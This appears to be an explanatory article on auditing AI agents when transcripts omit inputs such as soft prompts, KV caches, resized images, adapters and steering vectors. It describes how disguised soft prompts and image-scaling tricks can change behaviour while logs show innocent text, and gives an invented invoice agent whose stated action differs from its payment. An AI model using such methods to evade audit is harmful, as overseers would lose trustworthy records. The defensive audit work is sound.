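# Auditing AI agents when the transcript omits part of the model's input

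## What a model acts on and what a transcript keeps

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mail account or a payment system, so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. The software around the model usually keeps a log of each run, and when an agent does harm, an investigator starts with that log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives unauthorized purchases as one example of such harm and recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. These logs are mostly text. The transcript of a run is that logged text: the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. A language model computes on numbers, and the logged text is only one source of those numbers, so an accurate transcript can still omit an input that changed what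 the agent did.

In an invented case, a firm's accounts department runs an agent that pays suppliers. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from a paper merchant, with a bank account ending in 4471. The agent looks up the merchant in the firm's supplier register, which returns the same account. The agent then writes that it will pay the account on file, but calls the payment tool with an account ending in 9023. An auditor searches the transcript for 9023 and finds it only in the payment call. The instructions are ordinary, no message contains a planted command, and every tool result is correct.

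The number belongs to an open account at a real bank. Models sometimes get digits wrong, but a garbled number seldom matches an open account. The model could also have learned the number in training, in which case it is stored in the weights, or it could have taken the number from an input during the run that the log did not keep.

### One step of the agent

The step begins in the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses that word for all the code that runs between model calls. This code assembles the prompt, runs the tools, shortens old history, and reads and writes memory. For the invoice agent, the harness joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the invoice and the register's response into one long text. A tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits, each with an ID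 number. The model then looks up each ID in a table to get its embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for that token.

From that point on, the model processes vectors rather than text. *Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) describes the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as a mapping from one sequence of vectors to another. That description doesn't require the vectors to come from the table. Code with access to the model's input layer can supply a vector that matches no token, called a soft input. Researchers have used soft inputs to let a model reason without words. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) cites one such method, Coconut, which feeds the model's own internal vectors back in as the next step of its reasoning.

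The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes three more vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, describe the query as what a token is looking for, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it contributes. For the newest token, with query q, the layer computes a score q·kᵢ/√d against the key kᵢ of every token so far, including itself, where d is the number of entries in each vector. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation is called attention. If those keys and values include ones computed from an account number, the layer can give them weight, and the account number can affect whatever the model writes next.

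Recomputing every key and value for each new token would be wasteful, so the server stores them in a KV cache. It fills the cache while processing the prompt, then adds one key and one value per token in each layer. The last layer's output becomes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The software then picks the most likely token or draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). The agent produces its payment call this way, a few digits at a time.

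In an ordinary run, an auditor with the exact tokens and the model's weights could recompute the key-value cache, so in principle a log that omits it loses no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the keys and values of past tokens never change, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

A model attends to its key-value (KV) cache, not to the tokens themselves. *Agent Primitives* (2026) states, as the working assumption of a research programme, that what the model generates next depends only on the accumulated keys and values. Once anything other than the logged tokens has shaped the cache, the transcript no longer records everything the model acted on. Engineers sometimes arrange this on purpose through a latent handoff, in which one model passes internal vectors or its whole KV cache to another in place of a written message. *KVMARK*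 (2026) describes how the receiver continues as if it had generated that cache itself. Such handoffs are mostly laboratory work so far, since according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, deployed multi-agent systems still coordinate only in natural language. A transcript can also omit input by accident. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, show that a model can keep attending to a rejected draft after the application has deleted it from the transcript, if the serving session keeps its old cache.

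Logs are usually written at the outer edge of the system. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has draft conventions for logging calls to language models. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats each client call to the model as one record, covering the messages sent and the messages returned. The logging code captures text before the tokenizer runs and after sampling, but none of the vectors in between. By default, the conventions leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of the log because they are bulky and often sensitive, and an operator who turns recording on may still filter or truncate them. The conventions include a field for cached input, but it holds only a count of tokens, not their content.

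### When a record is complete

The conditioning state S is everything that determined the model's output distribution at a given step, whether or not anyone logged it. For the invoice agent, S includes the exact tokens, any soft inputs, the KV cache, any image of the invoice, the weights and any adapters (small add-on sets of weights) the server had loaded, and settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draw is. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) represents a latent handoff as p(y | X, C), the distribution of the receiving model's output y given its own input X and the sender's cache C. A text log of the receiver records X but not C. Any part of S that the auditor cannot recover from the record is an unlogged input.

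Let R be the record, meaning everything the auditor can read about the run, up to but not including the output in question. R excludes the output because including it would make the test below pass trivially. R also excludes the contents of any encrypted block in a log if the auditor lacks the key. The block may mathematically determine its contents, but such an auditor learns nothing from it.

Now take an output Y, say the account number in the payment call. The record is complete for Y when

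I(Y; S | R) = 0

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits and averaged over runs, how much better someone who knows R could predict Y after also learning S. If it is zero, learning S doesn't improve the prediction, but R still may not determine Y, because sampling is random and the same state can yield different outputs. A complete record lets the auditor work out the probabilities the model sampled from, but not which output the sampling would produce.

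The unlogged influence, I(Y; S | R), is at most the conditional entropy H(S | R), which is the average uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. This is because I(Y; S | R) = H(S | R) − H(S | R, Y), and the last term cannot be negative. If the auditor can fully recover S from R, H(S | R) is zero, and so is the unlogged influence.

Suppose the same transcript is consistent with two equally likely cache states, one clean and one holding leftover data from a rejected payment to 9023. Then H(S | R) is one bit. If the leftover data always redirects the payment, the influence is also one bit. If it redirects the payment half the time, the influence is about 0.31 bits. If the model ignores it, the influence is zero, and the record is complete for the account number even though the auditor cannot reconstruct the cache.

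A low average over many runs can mislead an investigator who is examining a single run, though. If the remains appear in only one run in a thousand but always redirect the payment when they do, their influence drops to about 0.011 bits per payment. Yet in the affected run, an unlogged input decided where all the money went.

A similar condition appeared earlier in computer security. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) considers a program with a secret input, a public input and a public output, and measures the leak as the conditional mutual information between the secret and the output, given the public input. When the leak is zero, the program has noninterference, which means that changing the secret has no effect on what the public sees. The same formula applies to auditing, although an auditor worries that the hidden input steered the output, rather than that an outsider will learn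 the secret from it. Ignoring the visible input can hide most of the leak. For a small example program with an 8-bit secret, *NIFuzz* (2025) calculates a leak of 0.5 bits given the visible input, but only about 0.0013 bits without conditioning on it. An auditor who pooled all of an agent's runs could miss an influence in the same way, and would find it by comparing runs whose transcripts match.

Auditors already use "complete" to mean that a record holds every event of its kind in its period, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) defines it. An agent's log that lists three emails is therefore incomplete if the mail gateway shows four. The invoice agent's payment log could be complete in this sense, matching the bank statement line for line, and still not show where 9023 came from.

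*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues roughly that an audit should record the actions that matter for policy, such as tool calls, approvals and database queries, in enough detail to reconstruct each one, rather than every internal state of the model. That seems right for establishing what the agent did. The firm can establish the amount, account and time of the payment, and can try to recover the money, without any of the model's keys or values. But it cannot establish from the actions alone why the agent picked that account, or whether tomorrow's invoices are safe. The completeness condition requires only the parts of S that affect the chosen output and that R does not already supply.

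### Omitted inputs, misprinted inputs and dead text

Records fail in three different ways, and each one misleads the reader differently.

The simplest failure is omission, where the transcript lacks something that went into the model. A stale cache is one example, but a much more ordinary one is the system prompt of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In the simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the harness loads about 4,200 tokens of core instructions before anything else. The user never sees these instructions, so a transcript of what the user saw omits them.

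A record can also misprint an input, showing something other than what the model received. Anthropic's Claude models reason in text before they answer, but according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the text developers can read is a summary written by a different model, and many models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. The full reasoning is also returned in encrypted form, and when the developer sends it back with the next request, the server decrypts it and puts the original into the prompt. So a log may show two sentences where the model had several pages. The mismatch can be worse with soft inputs, because a logging tool may print a soft input as the token with the closest embedding. Misprints are arguably worse than omissions, because an auditor who sees a gap in a log may ask what was there, while a plausible sentence gives no sign that anything is wrong.

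The remaining failure is dead text, which is text in the record that never reached the model at the step in question. Text that reached the model but made no difference is not a fault in the record. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that deletes old tool results on the server once a conversation passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens, and keeps only the three most recent tool uses. The client's copy of the history stays whole. Suppose the invoice agent had looked up sixty suppliers in the morning and paid them in the afternoon. The auditor would find the merchant's correct account in the transcript and assume that the model could see it when making the payment, but a placeholder might have replaced that lookup result in the model's input.

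That gap is easy to close if someone thinks to keep the settings and the server's response, which lists the edits the server made. The server clears the oldest results first, so an auditor with both records can work out what was left. Without them, finding the cause of a problem can be slow even for the people who wrote the code. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it would clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed code review and automated tests, and the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An outside auditor with only the transcripts would have found it much harder to identify.

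These failures are different from a model misreporting its own reasons. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misstate what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write the audit record instead of the model. Whether a stated reason is the real one depends on what happened inside the model, while completeness concerns what went into it, so a record can meet either standard without the other. The invoice agent wrote that it would pay the account on file, then paid a different one. That sentence is false as an explanation but may still be accurate as a log entry, because the model produced those words and they were part of its input when it wrote the account number.

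## How an input can change behaviour while its printed text stays the same

A soft input is a vector with no text of its own, so showing it in a log requires choosing text to represent it. A common method, nearest-token rounding, compares the vector with every embedding in the model's table and prints the token whose embedding is closest. This always correctly identifies an ordinary token, because the closest embedding is the token's own. But the token printed for a soft input can be a poor guide to what the vector does, and someone who controls the vector can choose its effect and its printed token almost independently.

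### Soft prompts as an engineering method

Most soft inputs come from ordinary engineering. A company that wants one language model to do many jobs can retrain the weights for each job, but then it has to store a full copy of the model for each one. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, left the weights of two early language models, GPT-2 and BART, unchanged and trained a short run of vectors to go in front of the input. They trained the vectors much as weights are trained, by running the model on examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the vectors to reduce that error. The vectors amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. With them, GPT-2 turned data tables into sentences about as well as a fully retrained copy. BART did somewhat worse than its retrained copy at summarising news, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

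Prefix-tuning supplies trained vectors at every layer of the model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept only those at the input layer, where token embeddings normally enter. A trained sequence of these vectors is called a soft prompt, and training it is called prompt tuning. The model computes Pr(Y | [P; X]), where P is the soft prompt, X is the embedded input that follows it, and Y is the output. Training changes only P. For the largest model they used, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, a prompt of five vectors takes just 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full retraining on small models but matched it on the largest.

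Because the weights stay fixed, one copy of the model can serve many tasks at once, each with its own soft prompt. An auditor who confirms that the weights match the published ones therefore still knows nothing about P.

Soft prompts are still in use. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, notes that repeatedly sending a model the same long instructions is wasteful, and presents soft prompts as a compact alternative. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) lists text classification, relation extraction and drug discovery among recent applications.

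Some developers also have a reason to want instructions that nobody can read. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 public applications and got more than 80% of them to reveal their system prompts. To keep the system prompt secret, they propose adding a soft prompt after the written instruction. Two earlier defences they compare it with, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the written system prompt with trained vectors. If the invoice agent used one of these two, its standing instructions would have no original text to log, and the operator would have had a legitimate reason for installing them.

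### A two-dimensional example

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show how an input can change a model's behaviour without changing the printed text. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, with A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0). If the first coordinate of its input is above 0.3, the model pays a new account. Otherwise, it pays the account on file. Token A therefore leads to the account on file and token B to the new one.

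A soft input at (0.4, 0) is a straight-line distance of 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B, so nearest-token rounding prints A. But 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.3, so the model pays the new account. An auditor who trusts the log and reruns the model on token A will see it pay the account on file.

The change from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0) is a sub-token perturbation, meaning a change to an embedding too small to alter the token it rounds to. A change to (0.6, 0) would not qualify, because the log would then print B. Rounding switches from A to B at 0.5, halfway between the tokens, but the model's decision switches at 0.3, so the log prints A for inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 even though the model treats them like B. If the two boundaries coincided, the printed token would reliably indicate this decision, but there is no obvious reason why they should coincide in a real model. Ordinary training on text uses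 only the vectors in the table, so it doesn't directly determine what the model should do at the points between them.

Any point whose first coordinate is below 0.5 is closer to A than to B, whatever its second coordinate, so the point (0.4, 7) prints as A even though it is far from both tokens. If the model also based some decision on the second coordinate, the log would contain no information about that coordinate.

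The printed text also depends on the rounding rule. Some tools choose the token with the highest dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. (0.4, 0) scores 0 against A and 0.4 against B under that rule, so the same vector prints as B. An auditor who finds rounded text in a log needs to know which rule produced it.

### The prompt waywardness study

Lester and colleagues tried to read their soft prompts by listing the tokens nearest to each vector. The five nearest tokens often formed a tight cluster, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science, often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest tokens. But the prompts made little sense when read as whole sequences.

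Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, then asked how far the printed text and the effect could diverge if somebody tried to separate them. Take a model, a task and a prompt length. Their hypothesis is that for any text of that length, however irrelevant, some soft prompt rounds to exactly that text and still does the task nearly as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. Let ℓ(p) be the error of prompt p on test data, p* the best unconstrained prompt, and t the chosen text. The hypothesis holds that there is a prompt p̃ with

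|ℓ(p̃) − ℓ(p*)| < Δ and round(p̃) = t

for some small Δ. The size of Δ may depend on the model, the task and the length, but the same Δ has to work for every text t.

To find such prompts, they trained each one to minimise

ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − e(t)‖² / L

where e(t) is the sequence of embeddings for the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets how much closeness to the text counts. The first term grows when the prompt does the task badly, and the second grows when the prompt drifts away from the text. In the main experiment γ was 0.01.

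Khashabi and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on five classification datasets. The model had to rate the sentiment of film reviews on a scale of two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5), sort news by topic (AGNews), separate subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and sort questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC). For the 62 texts, the researchers used 32 instructions written for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. They trained a prompt for every combination of dataset and text with three random seeds, producing 930 disguised prompts. Each prompt took about six minutes of computing.

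They compared task accuracy with that of an unconstrained prompt of the same length, and used a word-level F1 score to measure how well the rounded text matched the chosen one. This score combines the share of printed words that belong to the chosen text with the share of the chosen text that got printed. It reaches 100% when the words match completely, ignoring details such as punctuation and articles.

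| Dataset | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, disguised | Relative drop | Overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On four of the five datasets, the disguise lowered accuracy by at most 2% in relative terms, and the printed text matched the chosen text to 94% or better, which generally means at most one wrong word. Results for TREC were worse on both measures. Its overlap was 86%, or roughly two wrong words in a text of about fourteen, and Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective prompts for TREC are harder to learn.

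One prompt rounds exactly to a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range, yet it grades film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the average for an unconstrained prompt. When a prompt doesn't round exactly to its intended text, the wrong word can be a clue. Another prompt should have printed a sentence ending in "passive sheep" but printed "terrible sheep" instead, and "terrible" is one of the five labels in the film-review dataset. An auditor might well notice that word, but the C++ line contains no such error.

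As a control, Khashabi and colleagues wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts that rounded to them. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, the same as for the irrelevant texts. So a printed text that describes the task correctly is no sign that the vectors perform it better than vectors that print as irrelevant text.

When the text was only four tokens long, the overlap stayed below 60%, presumably because so few vectors leave little room to satisfy both demands. With fourteen or more tokens, the overlap was close to 100% and the loss of accuracy was small. Most real instructions are longer than that. Larger models also made it easier to fool an auditor. On SST-2, the loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% with the largest (1.5 billion).

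Khashabi and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. A vendor sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications and shows customers its rounded text, which describes a fair assessment. The actual vectors cause the model to rank applicants from a minority group lower. The customers test the prompt on a few applications, none from that group, and find nothing wrong.

### Why many vectors share one text

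An input vector can differ from a token's embedding and still print as that token. Let c be the token's embedding and D the distance from c to the nearest other embedding in the table. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than D/2 from c is more than D/2 from every other embedding, so it rounds to c's token. In the toy example, D is 1 for token A, so every input less than 0.5 from the origin prints as A. Khashabi and colleagues prove the general result for any proper measure of distance. The dot product, which they used in their experiments, isn't one, but it has the same weakness because doubling a vector doubles all its scores and leaves the highest-scoring token unchanged.

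Rounding thus divides the space of vectors into regions called Voronoi cells, one per token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this division to turn random points in a continuous space into text prompts, and treats each text as representing all the points that decode to it. A logging tool also maps many different inputs to the same text, though nobody intends it to. For a text of fourteen tokens, someone writing soft inputs can choose any point in each of the fourteen cells, and the printed text will be the same.

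The record is complete when I(Y; S | R) = 0, where R contains the rounded text and S contains the vectors. If the harness only supplies embeddings from the table, each text corresponds to one sequence of vectors, so the printed text loses nothing. Once soft inputs are possible, the printed text shows which cell a vector is in but not its position within the cell. The record is then complete for the account number only if the model's probabilities for that number are the same for every vector in the cell that could have occurred. Even one bit of information in the position is enough to choose between two accounts.

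Rounded text can still be accurate. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes testing it by giving the model the rounded text in place of the soft prompt and checking whether the model performs similarly. If it does, the rounded text is faithful. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) made that substitution in models that process both images and text, replacing each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch, and kept most of the benefit of the training. Those prompts came from ordinary training and nobody had tried to disguise them, so rounding can be informative about a soft prompt from an honest source. But the test requires the original vectors, so an auditor who has kept only the rounded text cannot run it.

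Many soft inputs aren't near any token. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) examined adapters that turn recorded speech into soft prompts for a language model. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real tokens had a median similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 to their nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for the speech vectors. Nearest-token rounding would still print a word for each speech vector, because some token is always the nearest.

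A log could print the distance next to the word, which would expose the speech vectors. This would help less with the prompts Khashabi and colleagues built, because their training pulled the vectors toward real embeddings. Being near a token also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. When *Are All Models Multimodal?* mapped speech vectors from one model into another, one method brought them as close to tokens as real tokens are to each other, but the receiving model still could not decode them.

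### How far the evidence reaches

The waywardness study used GPT-2, a model from 2019, so its measurements are now mostly of historical interest. No published work appears to have repeated it on a model from 2025 or 2026. Kongsomjit and colleagues, who trained soft prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, call nearest-token readings misleading, but they cite Khashabi and colleagues for this and did not repeat the experiment. They instead trained a second model to describe soft prompts in words, and its descriptions kept on average 32% of the original prompts' performance.

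The closest newer test is in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025). They altered the embeddings of arithmetic and common-sense questions given to five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, within limits that they describe as too small to change the tokens. They aimed to spoil the model's written reasoning while keeping its answer correct, but the answer often became wrong too. Among questions that a model had originally answered correctly, the altered embeddings produced a wrong answer 69% of the time on average for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3-8B and 16% for Mistral-7B. On one-step arithmetic alone, the figure was 98% for Qwen and 12% for Mistral.

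The search was designed to preserve the answers, so these failures are side effects, and a search for wrong answers would probably find more. But making a model fail is easier than making it do something in particular. In older work on a small model, Khashabi and colleagues produced a behaviour they had chosen while the input still printed as a text they had chosen, whereas Jiang and colleagues caused large disruptions in newer models without changing the printed text. Someone who wanted the invoice agent to write one specific account number would need the precision of the older work.

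Even random noise in the embeddings can change a model's word probabilities. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added small random numbers to the embeddings to find the steps where a model is unsure. In one puzzle about footballers swapping positions, Llama-3.1-8B had written "left" where "right" was correct. The noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295, so the model still preferred "left". The probability of a filler word in the same answer barely changed, from 0.252 to 0.248. The experiment measured sensitivity to noise and did not test whether the printed text would stay the same. Still, Wen and colleagues suggest that the sensitive words tend to be those that carry information from earlier in the text, and the digits of an account number seem to fit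 that description.

All five tasks in the waywardness study ask the model to pick one of at most six labels. Writing out a bank account number is harder, and the study doesn't show that a soft prompt that prints as innocent text could make a model do it. There is some evidence that a vector could if it didn't matter how it printed. Li and Liang cite work from 2020 in which researchers trained a single vector, without that constraint, to make an older kind of language model reproduce any sentence they chose. Someone could probably train a soft prompt that both prints as innocent text and makes a modern model write a chosen string, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it.

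Other research, which Jiang and colleagues review, has found that changes to embeddings can also weaken a model's safety training.

The most important limit is access, since every experiment here required writing vectors into the model's input, and most also required the weights to train those vectors. A user who can send only text has neither kind of access. Typed text reaches the model only as embeddings from the table, so in the toy example such a user can produce only (0, 0) and (1, 0). Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of leaked prompts, where the attacker works through the public interface and the platform operator who adds the soft prompt typically has the weights.

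This narrows the list of suspects for the invoice agent. If the invoice reached the model as text, the paper merchant could not have used a soft input, however carefully they worded it. A scanned invoice would need a separate check, because software turns images into vectors too. If the firm runs the model on its own servers, the suspects are the people who can change the harness, the serving code or the stored soft prompts, including any intruder who gained that access. If the firm rents the model through an interface that accepts only text, its staff could not have supplied the vector either, and the auditor would need to ask the provider.

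## Listing every path into the model that the log may miss

Soft inputs are only one way for something outside the transcript to reach a model. An auditor needs a list of all such paths before testing any of them. Computer security has a method for making these lists, which researchers developed to find the ways programs leak secrets.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer has them as evidence, but there is generally no sign when it passes the data to its owner. Confining the program means making such leaks impossible, and Lampson listed ways they could happen. The program could write to a file that its owner can read, or hide a few bits of the data in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also vary how much it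 computes and how often it uses the disk, so that another program on the same machine could pick up the data from changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended to carry information, such as the machine's speed. Security researchers now use it more broadly and distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored item and the receiver checks its value. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling a colleague around 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, the colleague produced two programs that had no ordinary connection. The first caused delays in fetching memory and the second timed them, so that a phrase typed into the first came out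 of the second within seconds.

An auditor of AI agents worries about what can get into a model unnoticed, whereas Lampson's customer worried about what could get out of a program. Both must find everything that one party can change and the other can detect. Timing matters less for the auditor because a language model has no clock. A delay can affect the model only if the surrounding software responds to it, for example by timing out on a slow server and sending the request to a backup model.

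Lampson thought that building a trustworthy system required listing every channel and blocking each one, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

### The shared resource matrix

Ten years later, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) made the search more systematic by putting it into a table. Each row is an attribute of something that several programs share, such as whether a file is locked. Each column is an operation programs can perform. A cell contains an R if the operation reads the attribute and an M if it modifies the attribute. In Kemmerer's example system, locking a file puts an M in the "locked" row, and checking whether a file is locked puts an R there. A program that is not allowed to send messages could therefore transmit bits by locking and unlocking a file while another program repeatedly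 checks the lock.

A storage channel needs four things. Both programs must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two programs must have some way to start the exchange and stay synchronized. The matrix shows whether the first three conditions are met, but Kemmerer admits that working out the fourth takes imagination.

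For an audit, the receiver is the model's own computation, and the matrix needs an extra column for the log. The fourth condition drops out, because a stale cache can misdirect a payment without anyone having planned it. A simplified matrix for a model server looks like this:

| Resource | Accept request | Load files | Process prompt | Generate token | Write log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message text | M | | R | | R |
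| Supplied vectors | M | | R | | |
| Image | M | | R | | |
| Tokenizer file | | M | R | R | |
| Adapter | | M | R | R | |
| KV cache | | | R, M | R, M | |
| Sampling settings | M | | | R | R |

The rows to investigate are those that some operation can modify and that the model reads but the log does not record. Here, that is every row except the message text and the sampling settings.

The matrix also has to show indirect reads. Kemmerer gives the example of a login operation that reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Another operation that reads only the list might still reveal something about the passwords. When one operation reads something that a second operation modifies, the first also gets an R for everything the second reads. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear. In the table above, generating a token gets an R for supplied vectors because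 it reads the KV cache, which the server filled while reading those vectors. Deleting the vectors or unloading an adapter after the server has processed the prompt therefore doesn't remove their influence from the cache. The analyst shouldn't extend the log column in the same way, since a log entry that merely depends on a vector doesn't let anyone recover it.

Kemmerer notes that the method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but cannot guarantee that none were missed. A matrix built from a plain-language description of a system will miss some channels, so Kemmerer recommends repeating the analysis on the code itself. For an agent, that means starting from the server's start-up command and the raw requests rather than from an architecture diagram.

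### Vectors, images and sound

The soft-input row describes a documented feature of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, an operator enables it with the flag `--enable-prompt-embeds`. A client can then put vectors into any message, including the system prompt, and mix them with ordinary text. The server inserts placeholder tokens where the vectors belong, then replaces them with the vectors. A log of token IDs would therefore show only placeholders at those positions, and a log of the text parts would leave no trace of the vectors. The request contains the vectors encoded as a string of characters, so a firm that stores whole requests can recover them.

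vLLM advises operators to enable the flag only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. Vectors of the right shape that redirect a payment would be a bigger problem for the invoice agent. Besides the harness, any software between it and the server could supply them, and some firms will have such software for good reasons. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends converting sensitive text to vectors before sending it, to reduce the risk of exposing it, and mentions proxy services that work on the vectors along the way. In its serving system Dynamo, NVIDIA has the front end check the encoding and size of the vectors and then skip tokenization. Neither check reveals what the vectors will make the model do.

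Customers of large hosted services generally cannot supply vectors directly. OpenAI's technical reference page *Cancel a response* describes model input as text, images or audio. But software usually converts images to a standard size and audio to a standard sampling rate before turning them into vectors, so an auditor who has the original file may not have what the model received.

Suppose the paper merchant's invoice arrives as a scan of 2,000 by 2,800 pixels, and the server shrinks it to 500 by 700. The simplest method keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, or one in sixteen overall. An attacker who sets those pixels determines what the small image shows, while the other fifteen-sixteenths can still show an ordinary invoice. A person viewing the original scan might mistake the altered pixels for scanner noise. Many resizing methods average neighbouring pixels instead, so the attacker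 would have to tailor the image to the method the server uses.

Resampling audio can create a similar weakness. If software reduces a recording to 16,000 samples per second without first filtering out high frequencies, a 15,000-hertz tone, which many adults can barely hear, becomes a clearly audible 1,000-hertz tone. Filtering the recording properly before resampling removes the tone.

Unlike a soft input, an image can come from an outsider. Anyone who can send the firm an invoice as an image can choose its pixels. The usual log may keep only a file name or a link, and the file behind a link can change. OpenAI returns the link to an input image only if the developer asks for it. An auditor with the original file and the same version of the resizing code can recreate the model's input on a self-run server, but only the provider can be sure of doing so on a hosted service. Some servers also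 let clients convert the image themselves. The vLLM forum thread *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests* describes how a client can send vectors already computed from an image, a video or a recording, so the server never receives the original.

### State that stays in the server

A KV cache can outlast the request that filled it. Many servers reuse stored keys and values when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. This is mostly harmless for an audit, because the cache can be recomputed from the tokens, apart from small rounding differences. The risk is higher when a server keeps a session open between turns and continues from whatever the cache holds. Shah and Kathrotia expect stale caches mainly in such sessions. They can occur without tampering, because earlier turns of the conversation write to the cache. Some servers don't expose the state of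 the cache, so Shah and Kathrotia's proposed audit record includes a flag for that case. Customers of a hosted service have to rely on the provider to manage the cache correctly.

In a latent handoff, the sending model passes internal state to the receiver, so all of the sender's input becomes indirect input to the receiver. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods. Some pass embeddings, some pass hidden states (the vectors that travel between layers), and others pass whole KV caches. One method, CIPHER, sends an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probability the sender gave each token. If the sender assigned 60% probability to one account and 40% to another, the receiver would get a blend of the two, but rounding that blend to the nearest token would print only one token. Liu notes that methods that pass hidden states require access to the internals of both models.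 A firm would therefore have to run open-weight models on its own servers, although a hosted provider could connect its own models this way.

Adapters change the model itself. Red Hat's *vLLM server usage* describes how an operator lists adapters in the server's start-up command, giving each a name and a file path. A log might record the name, but someone who can replace the file can change the agent's behaviour without changing the name or the command. Steering vectors are even harder to notice. The serving code adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at a chosen layer to push the model towards some behaviour, and the vector appears in no message. The operator of a self-run server controls both adapters and steering vectors. A hosted provider could also use either, and its customers would have no direct way to tell.

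### Why text does not fix the tokens

Even a perfect copy of the text may not identify the tokens that the model processed. In a toy vocabulary where "447" has ID 12, "1" has ID 3, "44" has ID 8 and "71" has ID 9, the string "4471" can be tokenized as [12, 3] or [8, 9]. Both print as the same four characters, but the model looks up different embeddings for them, computes different keys and values, and may assign different probabilities to the next token.

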